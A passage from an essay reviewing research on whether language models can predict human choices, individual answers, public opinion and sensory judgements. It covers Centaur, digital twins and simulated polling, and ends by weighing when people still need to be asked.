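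A larger test gives a better idea of what information such models use. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same collection of experiments. They then removed information from the text in stages and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained, averaged across 27 experiments and eight of the models.

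| What the models could read | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices, with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of details | −12% |
| Little more than the choices | −26% |

A negative figure means the models did worse than guessing. They evidently relied on what participants had seen and what followed each choice, so the strongest form of the claim that they used shortcuts can't be right. Part of the drop may have occurred only because the altered text was unlike the training material.

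These smaller models did much worse in unfamiliar experiments. On eighteen experiments from outside the collection, only three of the fourteen beat the best model without the extra training, though the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that the extra training did improve predictions on new tasks for Centaur, which is larger still. Following someone should help most in new kinds of situation, so it makes sense that outsiders have more trouble there.

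### Predicting a player and playing the game

A system can predict almost all of a person's moves and still be unable to behave like that person. Suppose Ben plays a hundred rounds on two slot machines. At first the left machine pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%, but after round 50 they swap without warning. Ben plays the left machine until round 56, when he notices the change and switches to the right one for good. A program that always predicts he will repeat his last choice is wrong only once after the first round. If the same program plays the game by repeating its own last choice, it never switches machines.

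*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on this game. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated player, a standard mathematical model of learning, well. But when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. In a second game, for which there was human data, Centaur again predicted choices well but played unlike people. People explored more when they had more rounds left to use what they learned, but Centaur didn't.

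The two teams disagree about this second game. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur won about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. Both results may be correct, because two players can win the same number of points and still change their behaviour at different times.

Other critics point out that Centaur lacks human limits, since it could recall more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times (Science, 2025). *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people reach their choices. A correct prediction therefore doesn't tell us why the person chose as she did, though this isn't an objection to using Centaur for prediction.

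A model that predicts people's choices well can still help researchers find the reasons behind them. In one experiment, people chose between two products using four experts' ratings. The researchers could explain most choices with a rule that people picked the product with more positive ratings and followed the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that broke this rule. When the researchers looked at these, they saw that people had sometimes chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability predicted choices about as well as Centaur, and it is easy to understand.

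### One person's answers

Friends usually want to know what a particular person will say, rather than what people in general do. Researchers try to make this kind of individual prediction with a *digital twin*, a language model given a real person's earlier answers so that it can answer new questions as that person would.

Early results looked good. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes digital twins that Park and colleagues made from interviews. On a standard social survey, the twins were 83% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers, compared with 74% for a model that knew only facts such as age and sex. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives similar figures for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 people each answered more than 500 questions. Twins built from that data were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people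 were at repeating their own answers.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same collection to take part in nineteen new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury shopping, and gave their twins the same questions. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

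| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Fourteen facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Random answers were already 63% accurate by this measure, so a figure above 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Adding hundreds of personal answers barely improved accuracy, although it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an example of two people who have similar backgrounds and rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Digital twins given only their backgrounds might both answer 3, while twins given all the personal information might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but the second pair correctly shows which person feels less in control.

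The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did clearly better. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could reproduce people's answers to personality questionnaires, also warns that a low average error may hide how little a digital twin resembles the person it is meant to represent. Many of the models gave answers close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

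### What kind of information helps

Some personal information does help, but Binz and colleagues (2026) found that telling models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to how well they predicted her choices in experiments. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model a person's choices in one task and asked it to predict her choices in another. They had collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did several of twelve tasks.

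Data on how a person had behaved in other tasks improved the predictions, even when those tasks were of a different kind. For example, the trained model predicted how a person would play slot machines from her choices in such tasks. It gave her actual choices a typical probability of about 46%, compared with 44% for Centaur. The difference is small, and part of it probably comes from training on these particular tasks. But the researchers found that the model's gains depended on having the right person's earlier choices, so it had learned something about individuals.

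Interviews also help AI systems predict people, but only to a limited extent. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes a test in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and housing. The best model correctly identified people's current beliefs 78% of the time, but predicted their answers in a new situation only 69% of the time. The people themselves gave the same answers two weeks later 86% of the time. One model's predictions for new situations got slightly worse as it read more of the interviews.

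The most revealing errors were about whether people would change their minds. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether someone's attitude would change, though when it judged that an attitude would change, it was right about the direction 89% of the time. A close friend often knows which piece of news would make you reconsider, even though she may not know your views on every hospital reform. Knowing this is part of understanding you, and the interviews didn't give GPT-4o enough of that knowledge.

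### What a population thinks

In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' errors about individuals often didn't cancel out when their answers were averaged. The twins' average answer differed reliably from the people's on 105 of the 164 questions and other measures. By the researchers' rough calculation, asking ten people would estimate the average about as well as all the twins did.

Models do much better on questions that pollsters have asked many times. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points, and increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 hardly helped. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.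 But *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation, also found that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly.

The opinions of small groups are even harder to predict. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test that came within four points for the whole population on common political questions, but was wrong by ten points on average for subgroups and by up to thirty for the smallest. Asking sixteen random people also gives an average error of about ten points if opinion is evenly split. Pew found that errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also reports that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

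These errors come partly from stereotyping. A model told that a man is a 60-year-old Republican may give the answer it associates with such men, while real 60-year-old Republicans disagree with each other. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 measures, although each twin was based on hundreds of one person's answers.

### Colour, pitch and taste from text

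A model's answers about the senses can show how much people reveal about experience when they talk. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh and colleagues asked early GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, pitches, tastes and other sensations are. The answers correlated with people's for all six kinds of sensation they tried. They put the colours in a circle and the pitches in a spiral, as people's judgements do. (People hear notes an octave apart as alike, though one is higher, so each turn of the spiral brings the same note round again.)

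Judging how similar colours are may be easier than it looks. The researchers named the colours by the codes that web designers use, which state how much red, green and blue light each colour contains, so a program could work out some of the similarities by arithmetic. Tastes have no such codes, so for those the models must have relied on what people have written.

All these judgements are about structural facts, which people can also learn without having the experience, as blind people do with colour. So the result doesn't show that the models know what anything tastes like.

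Models do less well when the questions concern the body. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu and colleagues report that models' ratings of words matched people's well on emotion and on how easily a word brings a picture to mind, but less well on how strongly a word is connected with each sense and with movements of each part of the body. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found the same pattern.

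That paper also suggests that models may not have mastered abstract words. It repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, and gave the same task to 21 models. The models' lists differed greatly and consistently from people's in how much they drew on the senses, feelings and social life. A model might rate "justice" much as people do and still not list the properties that come to people's minds when they hear the word.

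### Whether pictures close the gap

Training models on images might help if their trouble is that they have only read about the world, but the evidence so far is mixed. Xu and colleagues suggest that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts, but they found signs that models don't improve steadily as more senses are added. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models came closer to people's ratings, but all of them still differed from people more than people differed from each other. GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, a later model trained on text, images and sound together. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence against the value of training on images, but it does suggest that images alone don't close the gap.

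Binz and colleagues (2026) found that extra training to handle images made models slightly worse at predicting people's choices. Their experiments were in text, so the result is weak evidence about how well such models know what things look like. A photograph of a lemon could help a model learn the fruit's colour, but not its sourness or the feel of its peel.

### Why a correct description is not enough

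Suppose a chatbot describes a burned hand as hot and tight, with a throbbing that gets worse when the arm hangs down. The description is good, but the chatbot learned from similar descriptions written by many people with burned hands. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models exploit the connection between people's words and their experience without having that connection themselves. We should therefore expect a good description whether or not the chatbot has ever felt anything, so we can't use the description to determine whether it has.

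A friend who gives the same description could also have read it somewhere. But she has nerves like ours, she pulled her hand away from the pan, and she learned words like "sore" when she was hurt as a child. Knowing all this makes her words good evidence that she is in pain. We have much less background knowledge of this kind about a chatbot.

Mistakes in describing experience don't show whether a model has experiences either, because a creature can have an experience and describe it badly, as some human echolocators apparently do. If a model said red was closer to green than to orange, that would show it had learned the wrong facts about human colour vision, but not that it had no experiences of its own.

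Lewis's view of Mary is that knowing what red is like consists in abilities, and we can test some of them in AI systems. A model that accepts images can pick out the red tomato. But Lewis also counts being able to imagine red. Some systems can produce a picture of a tomato, but we would already have to know whether they have experiences to tell whether that counts as imagining one.

### Looking for signs of following

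It is hard to tell from a model's ratings whether it follows what people mean. In Iran, for example, a taxi driver may politely refuse a fare and expect the passenger to insist on paying. A model can explain this custom when asked. To follow the driver, it would have to recognise the custom when he says only that the ride was nothing, and know how many times to insist. A good test would let Iranians talk with the model and judge its replies, as in Collins's Imitation Game.

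Tests of humour have the same weakness. Language models can beat people at predicting which lines made an audience laugh, but this doesn't show whether a model could answer a joke in a way that keeps the conversation funny.

The closest evidence is how digital twins performed on different kinds of question. Peng and colleagues found that twins did relatively well on questions about conflict, helping others and personality, which is some evidence against the view that a model is bound to miss communal life. The twins did worse on politics and on questions where one answer was more respectable than another, apparently because they tended to give the respectable one. They were also more trusting than the people they represented, more knowledgeable, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. A twin that always answers politely and correctly would be a poor guide to someone who is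 unkind or poorly informed.

This may have more to do with how companies train chatbots than with chatbots' lack of a human form of life. Binz and colleagues found that models predicted people better before the training that turns them into helpful assistants, and that the gap had grown in newer models of one family. Predictions worsened most in experiments on language and reasoning. In one session from their collection, a participant had to say whether strings of letters were English words, and decided that "seaplane" wasn't one. A model trained to be right is unlikely to predict that answer. The models had no more of a human life before assistant training than after it, so a missing form of life can't explain the difference.

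It also doesn't easily explain why the twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. A model has never been rich or poor, so if it failed because it hadn't lived as people do, we might expect it to fail about equally with everyone. More likely, some groups have written more of the text it learned from. The model may therefore have come to share more of those groups' way of life, as Collins thinks people can do through talk. If so, it would need more and better talk to improve, rather than a body.

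So only some of the errors are where the claim about sharing would lead us to expect them. Models are weaker on sensation and movement, and Centaur lacks the limits of human memory. The pattern is less clear for social questions, and training explains some of it.

### When to ask people

A model can probably give a rough idea of public opinion on a frequently polled question. Psychologists can use a system like Centaur to estimate how predictable people's choices are in a familiar kind of experiment, or to find choices that their theories fail to explain. A designer could ask a model which of twenty colours people are likely to confuse, then check the answer with a few people.

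Real people should still provide the answers when the question is new, the group is small or the decision affects one person. For example, a council that wants to know what residents of one estate think of a proposed bus route would probably learn more by talking to sixteen of them than by simulating five thousand. A model can help the council write clearer questions.

The same is true of experience. A hospital could use a model to list the words patients often use for pain after an operation, which might help a frightened patient find the right one. But a nurse can't learn from the list how much this patient's knee hurts tonight. She should ask him or, if he can't speak, watch his face and how he moves his leg.
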